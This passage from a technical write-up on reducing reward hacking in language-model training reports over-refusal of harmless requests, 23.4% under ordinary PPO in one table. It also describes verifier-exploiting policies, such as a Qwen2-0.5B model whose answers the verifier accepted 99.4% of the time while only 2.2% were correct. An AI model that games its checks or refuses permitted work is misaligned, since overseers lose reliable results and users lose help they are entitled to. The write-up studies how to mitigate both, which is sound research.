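- **Ignore the hacking part** and maximise $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ alone.
- **Subtract it**, maximising $R_{\mathrm{clean}} - \eta R_{\mathrm{hack}}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty.
- **Cap it**, maximising $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$ while keeping the average of $R_{\mathrm{hack}}$ below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level. A multiplier on the penalty rises while the average is above the limit and falls when it is below, much as a thermostat regulates heat.

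The true reward in the next table comes from a gold reward model, and the gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The last column comes from a separate test of excessive caution.

| Objective | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Ignore the hacking part | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Subtract it | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap it | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

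Ignoring the hacking part brought most of the improvement, and penalising it brought somewhat more. A negative reward may help partly because the retraining includes a KL penalty for moving away from the model that already hacks. That KL penalty still favours hacking after the incentive is gone, and the negative reward counteracts it. Subtracting and capping did about equally well, but capping doesn't require the developer to choose $\eta$.

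This approach needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it targets, so it can't help with an exploit nobody has noticed. It also assumes that a feature is either good or bad. One group of hacking features consisted of hedging and deference, which are sometimes appropriate, so penalizing them could make the model overconfident. In the tests, the rate of appropriate refusals on harmful requests stayed around 91% for all three methods.

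### Reducing exploits without losing correct answers

A penalty can suppress hacking without making the policy better at its task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies when an intervention both suppresses hacking and improves the policy at its task. Its verifier is fixed and accepts every correct response but also some exploits. If $p$ is the share of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are exploits, the share of all responses that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 and $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5. The average reward rises, but the share of responses that are correct falls from 35% to 30%.

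Two effects determine whether $q$ grows. Exploits contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, which favours further growth. Learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones can also make exploits more or less likely, depending on what exploits share with correct responses. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the ratio of exploits to correct responses rises exactly when exploits are already more common.

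Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer exploits without sacrificing correct responses. The reason resembles Afrin and Shihab's for ensembles. The training record would look identical if exploits and correct responses swapped places, so an update that helped in one case would hurt in the other.

Audits supply the missing information about correctness. The proposed correction moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes audited exploits less likely, after removing any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Whatever probability the exploits lose must then go to correct responses. If $g$ is the direction in which the verifier's reward moves the parameters, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that makes exploits more likely, and $P_\perp$ removes the part of a vector that lies along $g$, exploits fall and correct responses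 rise when

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp \nabla p_H \rVert^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g.$$

The left side is the strength of the correction, weighted by $\lambda$, and the right side is the verifier's push towards exploits. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every exploit the policy might use.

In a small test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. With the correction, correctness was 97.2% when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a quarter. However, the model could often earn reward honestly because it had first learned from examples of which 30% were correct.

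The correction did much worse when *Audit Where Hacks Pay* adapted it to Countdown-Code. Late hacking reached 65%, compared with 15% for the same correction without the step that preserves the acceptance rate. This was a single run, and the guarantees don't apply to the modified version it used. But the result makes sense if the policy can't yet solve many of the problems. Such a policy can at first exploit less only by failing honestly more often, which lowers the acceptance rate, and the preservation step works against that. The reflected reward allows acceptance to fall, and it reduced late hacking to about 0.1% in the same environment.
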